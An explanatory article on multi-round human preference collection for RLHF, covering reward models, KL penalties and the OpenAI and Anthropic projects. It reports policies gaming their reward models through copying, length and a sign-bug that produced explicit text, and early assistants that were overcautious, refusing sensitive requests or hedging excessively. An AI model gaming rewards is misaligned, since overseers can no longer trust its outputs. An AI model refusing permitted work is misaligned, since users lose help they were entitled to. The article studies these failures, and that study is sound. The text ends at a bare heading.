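# Collecting human preference data for RLHF over several rounds

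## How a round of preference collection works, and why one round is not enough

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Before RLHF begins, the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus, and developers have usually trained it further to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). The model can then reply fluently to most requests, but neither kind of training compares one fluent reply with another. In RLHF, paid annotators make that comparison by choosing the better of two answers. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher with the reward model. Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and Atari games. It suits language because much of what people want from an answer is hard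 to define. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a humorous reply, which is very hard to define by objective criteria.

Developers run the stages of RLHF as a loop, although diagrams usually show them in a row. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the 2022 paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues wrote that collecting comparisons and training on them "can be iterated continuously". The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the production pipeline as "rarely a single pass". In each pass through the loop, called a round, annotators compare answers from the current model, and the developer then retrains the reward model, updates the language model and evaluates the result. The comparisons within a round often arrive in several batches.

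### One prompt through one round

Suppose a prompt asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. The language model in training, which reinforcement learning researchers call the policy, assigns a probability to every possible answer, so the developer can draw two different answers from it. One recommends blotting the stain and rinsing it in cold water, and the other recommends a hot wash. An annotator reads both and picks the first. The prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer together make up one comparison. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that "chosen" is a relative term. The model can learn from the pair even if both answers are wrong.

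Developers could ask for marks out of ten instead. Chaudhari and colleagues argue that a mark takes more effort and varies more, because the annotator has only the guidelines to measure against, whereas in a comparison the worse answer serves as a baseline. (Researchers have since questioned whether such choices always express a stable preference.)

The comparison now goes into the training data of the reward model. This is typically a copy of the SFT model whose last layer the developer has replaced, so that it reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the score r. To connect scores with choices, developers use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It sets the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B at σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training then minimises,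 over all comparisons,

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

| Score of chosen answer minus score of rejected answer | Predicted chance of the annotator's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| +3 | 95% | 0.05 |
| +1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| −3 | 5% | 3.05 |

If the reward model at first scores the rejected hot-wash answer one point higher, perhaps because it is longer, the loss on this comparison is 1.31. Each training step raises the score of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The size of the adjustment is proportional to the probability the reward model gave to the wrong outcome, which is 0.73 here and would be 0.27 if the chosen answer were one point ahead. If training puts the chosen answer one point ahead, the reward model predicts the annotator's choice with 73% probability and the loss falls to 0.31.

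The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores. Adding five points to every answer to the jumper question would leave it unchanged, so comparisons fix the scores only up to a constant for each prompt, as Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) note in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*. A score of 3 on one prompt and 2 on another therefore does not show that the first answer is better. Within a prompt, the size of the gap reflects how often annotators prefer one answer to the other. If many annotators judged this pair and 73% of them picked the cold water, the average loss would be lowest at a gap of 1. Reward model accuracy, the usual measure of the finished model, ignores the size of the gap. It is the share of held-out comparisons in which the chosen answer gets the higher score.

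### Updating the policy

The reward model can now score as many answers as the developer likes, with no annotator present. The developer trains the policy π to make the following quantity as large as possible:

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here x is a prompt, y is the policy's answer to it, and π_ref is a fixed reference model, usually the SFT model. The second term is the KL penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and the coefficient β sets how heavily that movement is penalized.

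The best policy under this objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β), then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the reference model gives the two jumper answers equal probability and the cold-water answer scores 1 higher. With β = 1, the best policy makes that answer 2.7 times as likely as the other; with β = 0.1, about 22,000 times as likely. A low β therefore relies heavily on the reward model being right. Chaudhari and colleagues note that a heavier penalty limits the damage from wrong scores but also gives up some of the gain from right ones, because it keeps the policy close to where it started.

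Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), one of three algorithms that recur in the documented projects, is a reinforcement learning algorithm that works in small steps. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and PPO makes the words of the answer more probable if the score was higher than expected and less probable if it was lower. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change any probability by more than a set fraction in one step. PPO needs a lot of memory. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) lists four large models that must be in memory together: the policy, the reward model, the reference model and a fourth network that estimates the expected score.

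Rejection sampling is a cruder method, in which the developer samples several answers to each prompt, keeps the one with the highest reward model score and fine-tunes the policy on it, as it would on an answer written by a person. This keeps the policy near its starting point. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses a formula in which picking the best of n answers moves the output distribution by a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is only about 6 even for n = 1,000.

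Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The formula for the best policy gives its probabilities in terms of the reward scores, so it can be rearranged to give the scores in terms of the probabilities. In the Bradley–Terry loss, β times the logarithm of π(y)/π_ref(y) can then replace r(y), because the unknown rescaling factor is the same for both answers and cancels. Dong and colleagues note that, in the ideal case, DPO leads to the same policy as the two-stage route, with less computation and tuning. DPO still learns only from the answers that annotators compared, so the difficulties that follow apply to it too.

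### Why the reward model goes out of date

After the update, the policy answers the jumper question differently. Perhaps it now always begins by recommending cold water, warns against heat and lists six products. No annotator has compared answers like these, because the old policy hardly ever wrote them. The reward model still scores them, by extending whatever pattern fitted the old answers.

Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. Suppose the longer answer was always the better one in the comparisons annotators made. The reward model learns that longer is better, and the policy lengthens its answers well past the point where length helps. Gao and colleagues report seeing this in other experiments with the InstructGPT set-up, where trained policies wrote very long answers to questions that called for short ones.

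The policy can move far from the old answers. Dong and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2022 training run, in which the ratio between an answer's probability under the trained policy and under the initial one was on average more than e^25, or about 70 billion. That ratio is for whole answers. Spread evenly over a 200-word answer, it amounts to making each word about 13% more likely.

Overoptimisation occurs when a policy is trained against a reward model for so long that the reward model's score keeps rising while the real quality of the answers falls. Measuring this with people would take an enormous number of judgements, so Gao and colleagues replaced the annotators with a large fixed reward model and treated its scores as true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimised policies against the smaller models. True quality rose, peaked and then fell. For reinforcement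 learning, the curve followed d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers moving outside the range of the reward model's training data.

A developer might try to avoid this without a second round by using a KL penalty or by buying many more comparisons at the outset. In these experiments, the penalty worked like early stopping. True quality depended on how far the policy had moved, and the penalty only made it stop sooner, though the authors warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tested how much extra comparisons help, again with a large reward model in place of annotators. They varied the number of comparisons M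 from 600 to 300,000, all between answers from one fixed policy, and found that the best attainable gain in quality tracked the square root of log M. Over that range, M grows 500-fold and the square root of log M grows by about 40%. Their theory also implies that the KL budget, which limits how far the policy can safely move, should grow only with the logarithm of M. A developer who keeps enlarging the first dataset therefore pays more and more for each further improvement. The theory does not cover comparisons that follow the policy as it changes, as they do when data is collected over several rounds.

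In a new round, annotators compare the new policy's answers, so the reward model gets training data from the region where the policy now operates. These comparisons are called on-policy data. In reinforcement learning, the term strictly means data from the very latest version of the policy. Lambert explains that people use it more loosely for preferences, to mean answers from the current family of models, because closely related models write in similar ways. Collecting such data has some theoretical support. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives an error bound with a separate term for the mismatch between the reward model's training data and the policy's answers. Collecting comparisons nearer to the policy can shrink that term, but the analysis gives no rule for how many to collect. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on Meta's social chat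 models in production, found that reward models consistently improved on a new batch once they had trained on it.

Gao and colleagues used their curve to make a rough estimate of how much several rounds should gain. If a and b stay the same in every round and the distances add up, then covering a total distance d in k rounds instead of one raises final quality by b · d · log k. Four rounds would add 1.39bd, and eight would add 2.08bd. Gao and colleagues note that the estimate cannot hold for arbitrarily many rounds. More rounds also do not reduce the part of the shortfall that comes from noise in the scores. Later experiments have measured the effect of repeated rounds directly.

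### Agreement and noise

Disagreement among annotators limits the accuracy a reward model can reach in any round. Suppose every pair of answers has a majority view, and each annotator independently matches it 80% of the time. Two annotators make the same choice when both match the majority (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or both depart from it (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), so they agree 68% of the time. A perfect reward model, which always predicts the majority view, would match individual annotators' choices only 80% of the time. No reward model could exceed this limit, which is called the noise ceiling. A reward model with 75% accuracy would predict an annotator's choices better than a second annotator could, which is possible because it has averaged over many people's errors. Accuracy of 90% would be a reason to check whether test comparisons had leaked into the training data.

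Real agreement rates are harder to interpret because they don't show how much the difficulty varies from pair to pair. Ouyang and colleagues report that their annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time and that their reward models reached 72.4% accuracy. If every pair were equally hard, that agreement rate would imply a ceiling of about 84% on reward model accuracy, and the models would have had considerable room to improve. If instead everyone agreed on 45% of the pairs and the other 55% were coin tosses, the agreement rate and the ceiling would both be about 72.6%, and the models would have been almost as accurate as possible. The actual ceiling is presumably somewhere in between, and a developer can find out where only by having several annotators judge the same pairs.

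*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) collected preferences from five professional graphic designers on each set of machine-made images. A single designer matched the panel's majority about 74% of the time. A small model trained on the designers' choices reached 61%, and none of nine existing systems got above 55%, so in graphic design the models still limited accuracy more than disagreement among the designers did.

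Random noise harms training less than one might expect from these figures. Aouad and colleagues repeated their experiment with simulated noise that reversed 33.6% of the 300,000 choices, and quality still grew with the number of comparisons in much the same way, though the fit was slightly looser. Errors that annotators share can be more harmful. If most annotators favour the longer answer out of habit, more comparisons will strengthen the reward model's preference for length, and a high agreement rate will make the data look sound.

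### What every developer has to decide

The loop leaves several choices open, and the documented projects made them differently. One is who judges, which affects the results. Ouyang and colleagues split their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy fell from 72.4% on the annotators used for training to 69.6% on the held-out group. The drop was small, but all these annotators had passed the same screening test. Contractors, subject experts, ordinary users and other AI models may differ from one another much more.

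The developer also chooses which answers to show the annotator. Both can come from the current policy, or one can come from an earlier version or a different model. If the reward model already predicts the preferred answer with 95% confidence, it learns almost nothing when the annotator agrees. The annotator's choice between two nearly identical answers is close to random.

Choosing the better of two answers is quick, but many projects also record preference strength, meaning how much better the chosen answer is. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that doesn't allow ties. Some developers collect preference strength and then discard it in training, but *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that reward models trained on graded judgements were better calibrated and made less confident predictions when the difference between two answers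 was subtle.

Long rounds leave the policy training against an outdated reward model, but retraining more often may bring in too few comparisons per round to learn from. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

The last step is to judge whether the round succeeded. The reward model's own score is not enough, because it also rises during overoptimisation. The reward model's accuracy on old comparisons is little guide to its accuracy on the new policy's answers. Ouyang and colleagues therefore used human judgements. Annotators compared each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline, on prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training. The main result was the win rate, the share of comparisons in which annotators preferred the model's answer. This test takes annotator time in every round,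 and the annotators are often the same people whose choices trained the reward model.

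## OpenAI's summarisation and InstructGPT projects, 2019 to 2022

OpenAI developed its method of collecting comparisons over three projects. In the first, annotators judged outputs while the policy was still training. The second, also on summarisation, collected comparisons in large batches and supervised annotators much more closely. The third, InstructGPT, extended the method from summaries to general requests from OpenAI's customers.

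### Collecting while the policy trains

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) started from GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. They trained it to continue passages of fiction in a cheerful tone or with vivid physical detail, and to summarise news articles and posts from the forum Reddit. Annotators working through Scale AI, a data-labelling company, saw four outputs at a time and picked the best. Showing four outputs rather than fewer made better use of the time annotators spent reading the source text.

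In the online version of the experiment, PPO generated 2 million outputs in one continuous run, and annotators received fresh ones throughout. The researchers fixed in advance how many judgements they wanted before output number n:

l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀)(1 − (1 − n/T)²).

Here N₀ is the number of judgements collected before training, N is the final total and T is 2 million. Under the formula, three quarters of the judgements to be collected during training had to be in by the halfway point, so annotators did most of their work early. Training paused whenever they fell behind. The researchers trained the reward model before the run and 19 more times during it, each time from scratch on all the judgements collected so far. In effect, the run consisted of 20 short rounds, with regular test comparisons against the original model instead of separate evaluations.

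Online collection didn't help on the fiction tasks, where a policy trained on 5,000 judgements of the original model's outputs did about as well as one trained on 5,000 judgements collected online. For summaries, where the policies were trained on 60,000 judgements, annotators preferred the online policy 64% of the time on Reddit posts and 65% on news. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit.) This is fairly weak evidence for online collection, because results varied considerably between training runs, which were expensive to repeat with human annotators. On Reddit posts, annotators even preferred the policy trained on 30,000 judgements to the one trained on 60,000 in 60% of cases.

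### Why annotators rewarded copying

The summarisation policies learned to copy. The one trained on news took whole sentences from the article 98% of the time, and the one trained on Reddit did so 71% of the time. Annotators preferred the policies' summaries to summaries written by people in 84% of cases for news and 96% for Reddit. They preferred a baseline that copied the first three sentences of the source to the policies' summaries.

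Copying is an easy way to be accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found that 29 of the copying policies' news summaries and 26 of their Reddit summaries contained only statements supported by the source text. For a model fine-tuned on human-written summaries, the counts were 19 and 8. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the company's announcement of the work, attributed the copying to the instructions, which had only asked annotators to ensure accuracy. The instructions printed in the paper had further criteria, including that a summary be useful and state the important points, but they didn't ask annotators to penalise copying.

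Accuracy alone doesn't explain why annotators ranked three copied sentences above a human-written summary. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that annotators were saving time by mainly looking for copying, since it is very easy to check whether a sentence appears in the source.

Online collection made poor annotation hard to catch. Scale AI had a few trusted annotators judge a large set of examples, kept the ones they agreed on, and mixed them into the freelancers' work as hidden tests. The tests all used outputs from the original model. As the policy changed, its outputs stopped resembling those in the tests, so a freelancer could in principle tell a test from real work. By the time Scale AI had identified a poor annotator, the reward model might already have trained on that person's choices. The researchers often noticed a drop in quality only after a run had finished.

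The researchers at first asked annotators to rate outputs from 1 to 10, but the ratings drifted during training as annotators adjusted to the changing outputs. A bug in any one part of the system stopped everything. One bug reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty, so the policy learned to write fluent text that annotators would rate poorly. Because the instructions told annotators to give low ratings to sexually explicit text, the policy soon wrote only that. The researchers were asleep during the run and found out only when it was over. They suggested that any annotator should be able to halt a run, as workers can halt a Toyota assembly line.

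Ziegler and colleagues concluded that online collection had been a mistake in practice, though they thought it had produced their best summaries. They proposed to collect a batch of labels, train the reward model, freeze it while the policy trained, and label the new policy's outputs for the next batch. The researchers would no longer have to check label quality as fast as PPO ran, and they could debug each part separately.

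### Large batches and closer supervision

OpenAI's second summarisation project, published in 2020, followed this plan. The researchers sent annotators a large batch of comparisons, retrained their models on everything collected so far, and repeated. Each comparison showed two summaries of a Reddit post, which could come from the current policy, the SFT model it started from, the post's human author or other baselines. The released dataset contains 64,832 comparisons, not many more than in 2019, but the researchers changed how they handled annotators far more.

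The researchers first did the task themselves and used that experience to write detailed instructions. Annotators could ask questions in a shared chat room and received regular feedback, both during onboarding and afterwards. They wrote down what each summary seemed to say before they saw the post, which revealed ambiguities that reading the post first would have hidden. They then gave their preference on a nine-point scale that also recorded how confident they were. Some comparisons went to several annotators, and the researchers judged a share of the comparisons too, so that they could track how often each annotator agreed with the researchers throughout the project.

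Annotators ended up agreeing with researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The 2019 figures are much lower, but they come from choosing among four summaries, which is harder than choosing between two. Two people guessing at random would agree 25% of the time with four summaries and 50% of the time with two. The last two columns below rescale the figures so that guessing counts as 0% and perfect agreement as 100%.

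| Reddit summaries | Annotator and researcher agree | Two researchers agree | Annotator and researcher, rescaled | Two researchers, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, best of four | 38% | 61% | 17% | 48% |
| 2020, better of two | 77% | 73% | 54% | 46% |

Researchers agreed with one another about equally well in both projects, which suggests that the judgements were about equally hard. Annotators went from far below that level to roughly matching it. The 2019 starting point is uncertain because the paper gives 46% in its main text and 38% in its appendix, but even 46% would rescale to only 28%. Nobody tested how much of the improvement came from the batches themselves and how much from the training and feedback that the batches gave researchers time for.

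Annotators preferred summaries from one of the new policies, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size.

The researchers also tested what happens when a policy is trained too heavily against the reward model. They trained a series of policies against an earlier version of the reward model, with progressively weaker KL penalties, and asked annotators to compare each policy's summaries with human-written ones. With light training, the summaries improved, as the reward model predicted. With heavier training, the predictions kept rising while annotators' preference for the summaries fell. With the heaviest training, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with annotators' choices. Gao and colleagues later measured the same pattern using a large reward model in place of people. The 2020 result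 shows that the pattern also appears with human annotators, even carefully supervised ones, so better labels alone do not prevent overoptimisation.

### Choosing forty annotators for InstructGPT

Annotators can check a summary against its source, but InstructGPT had to handle whatever customers typed into OpenAI's test interface. This included requests for stories, lists of ideas, advice and rewritten text, and some of it was sensitive. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 annotators through Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork. They kept the team small so that they could stay in close contact with people doing the task full-time.

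Candidates took a screening test with four parts:

- They flagged prompts and answers that could arouse strong negative feelings, for example because they were toxic, sexual or political. The researchers had flagged the same items and measured agreement.
- They ranked several model answers to customers' prompts by overall quality, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own.
- They wrote answers to a small set of sensitive prompts that called for nuance. The researchers marked each answer from 1 to 7.
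- They named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. The researchers wanted a team that could cover many groups between them, but for legal reasons could not hire by demographic criteria.

The researchers set soft cutoffs of about 75% agreement on flagging and on ranking, and an average mark of about 6 for the written answers, but the final selection was subjective. Researchers in the 2020 project had agreed with one another only 73% of the time, so a much higher cutoff for ranking would probably have required more consistency than those researchers had shown.

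The researchers kept changing the instructions after the annotators had started. They rewrote confusing passages and changed the questions annotators answered about each output. At one stage they asked whether an output was potentially harmful, but they dropped the question because it required too much guessing about how someone would use the text. They asked about narrower things instead, such as whether the output contained violent content or denigrated a protected class.

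The instructions differed most between training and final evaluation. While annotators produced training data, the instructions told them to prioritise helpfulness to the user. For the final evaluation, the instructions generally put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because the researchers cared most about these. Annotators therefore judged the finished policy by a different standard from the one the reward model had learned. This makes the reported win rates a less clear measure of how well training worked, though if anything the mismatch should have lowered the trained models' win rates.

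### Ranking four to nine answers at once

To produce data for the reward model, an annotator saw four to nine answers to the same prompt. They rated each answer from 1 to 7 and answered the yes-or-no questions about it, then ranked all the answers. The interface encouraged ties between answers that seemed equally good, and the researchers left tied pairs out of training.

Ranking K answers produces K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so an annotator who read a prompt once could produce 6 comparisons by ranking four answers, or 36 by ranking nine. The 33,207 training prompts therefore yielded roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons before ties were removed.

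Comparisons taken from one ranking give less information than the same number collected separately, because if an annotator ranks A above B and B above C, the comparison of A with C follows. Each answer in a ranking of K answers also appears in K − 1 comparisons. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model trained on the same answer up to eight times in a single pass and overfitted, which means it fitted the training answers at the expense of new ones.

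Ouyang and colleagues solved this by training on all the comparisons from one prompt together. The reward model scores each of the nine answers once, and the loss is the Bradley–Terry loss averaged over the 36 pairs. The training step then adjusts the model once for the whole ranking. Because the loss is an average, a prompt with nine answers counts no more than a prompt with four. The method also saves a lot of computation, because the model processes each answer once instead of once for every pair. They report that it made the model much more accurate on held-out comparisons.

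### Three steps, repeated in part

The InstructGPT paper became known for a diagram of three steps: fine-tune on example answers (SFT), train a reward model on rankings, and train the policy with PPO. OpenAI repeated the second and third steps only to a limited extent. Most of the comparisons came from SFT models and "some" from PPO policies, but the paper gives no numbers. For the final models, OpenAI trained one 6-billion-parameter reward model in a single pass over all the comparisons and used it for policies of three sizes. The paper doesn't compare policies from successive rounds.

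For InstructGPT, OpenAI also collected prompts more than once. Customers seldom gave plain instructions to GPT-3, the model on which InstructGPT was built, so annotators wrote the prompts for the first version, which OpenAI released for testing in early 2021. Customers sent the early InstructGPT models the kind of request that later models needed to learn from, and these prompts then made up 80% of the reward model's training prompts and all of the prompts for PPO.

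The gain was large even without full repetition. Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's in 85% of cases. They also preferred the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. These results are good evidence for training on comparisons, but little evidence about the value of further rounds. Anthropic retrained its assistant about once a week, so its work is a better test of further rounds.

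### Whose preferences the model learned

One objection to the screening test is that it selects people who share the researchers' taste. Two of its parts measured agreement with the researchers, and the researchers marked another. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that such tests treat annotators as an extension of the designers' own judgement. In a sense, the selection continued after hiring. *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022), a critical reading of the InstructGPT paper, compares the onboarding and detailed instructions to the reinforcement of the language model itself.

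Ouyang and colleagues have some evidence against the objection that screening selected like-minded annotators. They hired a second group from the same two companies, without the screening test, who produced no training data. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the screened annotators, so the main result evidently did not depend on the screening test. Its members also agreed with one another more often than the screened annotators did, 77.3% of the time against 72.6%, whereas one would expect less agreement if screening had selected like-minded people. The difference may have another cause, such as easier pairs, so it does not establish that screening made annotators more diverse.

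The evidence doesn't cover the effect of the instructions given to annotators, which may matter more. Ouyang and colleagues had told annotators to reward epistemic humility, meaning a willingness to admit uncertainty, and they suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT hedged too much. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, the model answered that there was no way to predict it accurately. The researchers' preference seems to have passed through the annotators and the reward model into the policy, with a result the researchers didn't want. They acknowledge that the effect of different instructions on the data and the model needs more study.

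The 2019 summaries that copied their source text show the risk of checking annotators' work too little. Researchers had little contact with annotators, and the policy learned from a shortcut that nobody had chosen as a standard. Some checking against the researchers' judgement seems necessary for annotators to do the intended task. Such checking is easier to defend when annotators judge whether a summary is faithful to its source than when they judge whether a political answer is offensive. The InstructGPT test covered both kinds of judgement.

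Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they aligned the model to their annotators, who were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and to themselves, since they wrote the instructions and settled difficult cases in the chat room. Customers also influenced the model by supplying most of the prompts. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that had begun with its own employees, which biased the group towards the company's own networks. These customers did not represent everyone who used language models, let alone everyone affected by them. Ouyang and colleagues do not claim that any of these groups is the right one. They doubt that one model could satisfy everybody, and suggest training models that can adapt to the preferences of different groups.

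To save money, OpenAI had only one annotator judge most of the comparisons. For those comparisons, the reward model's training data did not show whether all 40 annotators would have made the same choice.

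## Anthropic's weekly updates of its first assistant, 2022

Annotators for InstructGPT ranked answers to prompts written beforehand, mostly by customers. At the AI company Anthropic, annotators wrote prompts while talking to the model. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company trained language models with up to 52 billion parameters on these conversations. For about five weeks of the project, the researchers retrained the models roughly once a week and had annotators talk to the new versions.

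### Two answers at every turn

An annotator typed a message into a chat window, such as a request for advice or for help with a piece of writing. Two answers appeared, either from one model or from two different ones. The annotator used a row of buttons between them to mark which one they preferred and how strongly. The chosen answer became part of the conversation, and the annotator replied to it. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. The researchers left out the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally in training.

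Annotators did one of two tasks. In the helpfulness task, they asked for help with any text-based task and chose the more helpful and honest answer. In the red-teaming task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, such as toxic language or help with planning a bank robbery, and chose the *more harmful* answer. This let them make each conversation as harmful as they could, which suited other research at Anthropic on harmful behaviour.

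Having annotators choose the more harmful answer during red-teaming was less suitable for training. After the first turn, the conversation had already gone in a harmful direction, and the comparisons contained almost no examples of a model responding well. Models could learn from them what to avoid, but they could avoid it simply by refusing. Many early policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything sensitive, for instance recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had trained too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness, and partly corrected this by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. They had wanted a "hostage negotiator", a model that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it. To train one, they advised other developers to have annotators mainly choose the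 better answer. This requires careful instructions, because in early trials some annotators found it confusing to provoke harmful answers while choosing the least harmful one.

A reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance on harmlessness comparisons, and vice versa. Reward models trained on a mixture could learn both, and larger models depended less on the proportions of the mixture.

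### Choosing annotators by how they wrote

Anthropic selected workers by their writing, whereas OpenAI had tested how closely candidates' judgements matched the researchers'. Anthropic's researchers invited only US workers with the "Master" qualification on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. They then read conversations by the roughly 20 most prolific workers, who had produced about 80% of the data, and kept those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied. They hired others through Upwork after similarly light vetting.

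Anthropic had around 30 regular annotators, about half from Mechanical Turk and half from Upwork, who discussed difficult cases with the researchers in a shared chat channel. A larger group from Mechanical Turk worked less regularly, mostly on red teaming. The Mechanical Turk members of the regular group usually supplied 80 to 85% of its comparisons each week. They were paid by the task, which encouraged speed. The researchers found it easier to encourage very good conversations on Upwork, where they could pay by the hour. Anthropic still hires workers for this kind of judgement. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, as quoted by the website ConductAtlas, lists preference selection and adversarial testing among their tasks.

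Anthropic selected annotators for their writing because its researchers conjectured that people who write well and hold interesting conversations also judge answers well. The researchers measured agreement only afterwards, on about 320 comparisons, and found that they and the annotators made the same choice about 63% of the time, compared with 77% in OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project. On a scale where random guessing scores 0% and perfect agreement scores 100%, these rates are 26% and 54%.

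Bai and colleagues called their agreement rate poor but suspected the sample was unusually hard, because reward model accuracy was several points lower on it than on the full test set. Their largest reward model matched the researchers' choices slightly more often than the annotators did, even though it was trained on theirs. This suggests that much of the disagreement was random error, which training averages out, and that annotators as a group had roughly the same standard as the researchers.

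Anthropic gave only light instructions, partly because the project was meant to test a training method and the researchers did not want to prescribe what "helpful" and "harmless" mean. They also thought human feedback was most useful where people have intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to write down. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give as good a return on the money as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset, but they didn't collect such a dataset to compare.

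The researchers did try more conventional quality checks. Test examples with known answers, which Scale AI had used for OpenAI in 2019, are hard to use when each annotator has a different conversation. The researchers also had annotators review one another's conversations, but those who raised difficult subjects often got lower agreement scores, because it is harder to choose between answers in a sophisticated conversation. Selecting annotators by agreement could therefore have removed some of those who had the most useful conversations. Frequent model updates made checking quality even harder, because the answers under review kept changing.

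The instructions were more detailed on honesty. They told annotators that the assistant had no internet access and often invented web addresses, and gave an example of a bad answer that sent a pet owner to a made-up website. Annotators still often preferred answers with links that didn't work, even though dead links are about the easiest falsehoods to catch. The researchers had not expected them to do much fact-checking.

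The reward model had a similar weakness. In its three most confident mistakes on a separate set of test questions, it scored an impressive but misleading answer above an admission of ignorance. In the worst case, the misleading answer was a fluent account of American presidential elections that gave the total number of electors as 270 instead of 538. Anthropic's researchers had written that answer, so it was unlike the model-written text in the training data.

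### Three sources of comparisons

The answers that annotators compared came from three kinds of model:

| Source of the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Starting model with rejection sampling | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF policies, updated about weekly | 22,000 | 0 |

Anthropic trained the starting model with a technique called context distillation. It gave a language model a prompt containing sample conversations with a good assistant, recorded which words the model then rated as probable, and trained the model to give those words similar probabilities without the prompt. Unlike InstructGPT, the starting model had not learned from example answers written by annotators.

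After training a reward model on the first comparisons, Anthropic used it to improve the answers that annotators saw. For each message, the system usually drew 16 answers from the starting model and showed only the one with the highest score. By the formula for picking the best of n, this moves the output distribution by a KL divergence of only about 1.8, so these answers were still fairly close to what the starting model would write. Unlike most projects that use rejection sampling, Anthropic did not fine-tune the model on the winning answers.

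The RLHF policies could move much further. They supplied about a seventh of all comparisons, all about helpfulness. The evidence for weekly updating is therefore little help in judging whether it would also have improved harmlessness. Some of these comparisons, fewer than 10%, may have included an answer that an annotator had edited. Annotators hired through Upwork could correct one of the model's answers, and the researchers recorded the edited version as better than the original.

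### What happened each week

Bai and colleagues had found that their reward models became less reliable at high scores, and attributed this to a shortage of comparisons between very good answers. A policy trained to score highly should produce such answers. About once a week, they put their best policy in the chat window to collect new comparisons. They added these to all the earlier ones, trained a new reward model on the combined data, and then trained a new policy against it with PPO. They called this procedure iterated online RLHF.

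Anthropic's "online" method was closer to the large batches of 2020, but on a faster schedule. In OpenAI's 2019 project, "online" meant that annotators worked while PPO was running.

The researchers retrained the policy and the reward model from scratch for each update. The policy started from the context-distilled model, so the previous week's policy influenced the new one only through annotators' comparisons of its answers. The reward model started from a language model already trained on comparisons drawn from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, and was then trained for one pass on the annotators' comparisons. Anthropic didn't try training the same pair of models further with each update, though later studies have tested in simulation what to carry over between rounds.

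The KL penalty had very little effect in these runs. Its coefficient was 0.001, so even a KL divergence of 100, more than the policies typically reached, reduced the reward by only 0.1. A score difference of that size raises the predicted chance that an annotator prefers the higher-scoring response from 50% to 52.5%. Anthropic's researchers thought the penalty might be unnecessary. In practice, correcting a policy that had learned to exploit the reward model depended mostly on collecting new comparisons.

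Reinforcement learning also tends to narrow the range of answers a policy gives. If annotators had talked only to the latest policy, they would often have had to choose between two similar answers, and the next reward model would have learned about a small range of behaviour. The researchers therefore deployed several snapshots at once, saved at different points in a training run and in different weeks, along with policies trained on different mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness data. They said this "perhaps" made the data more diverse. Annotators' choices between snapshots also showed which models were better.

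### From choices to Elo scores

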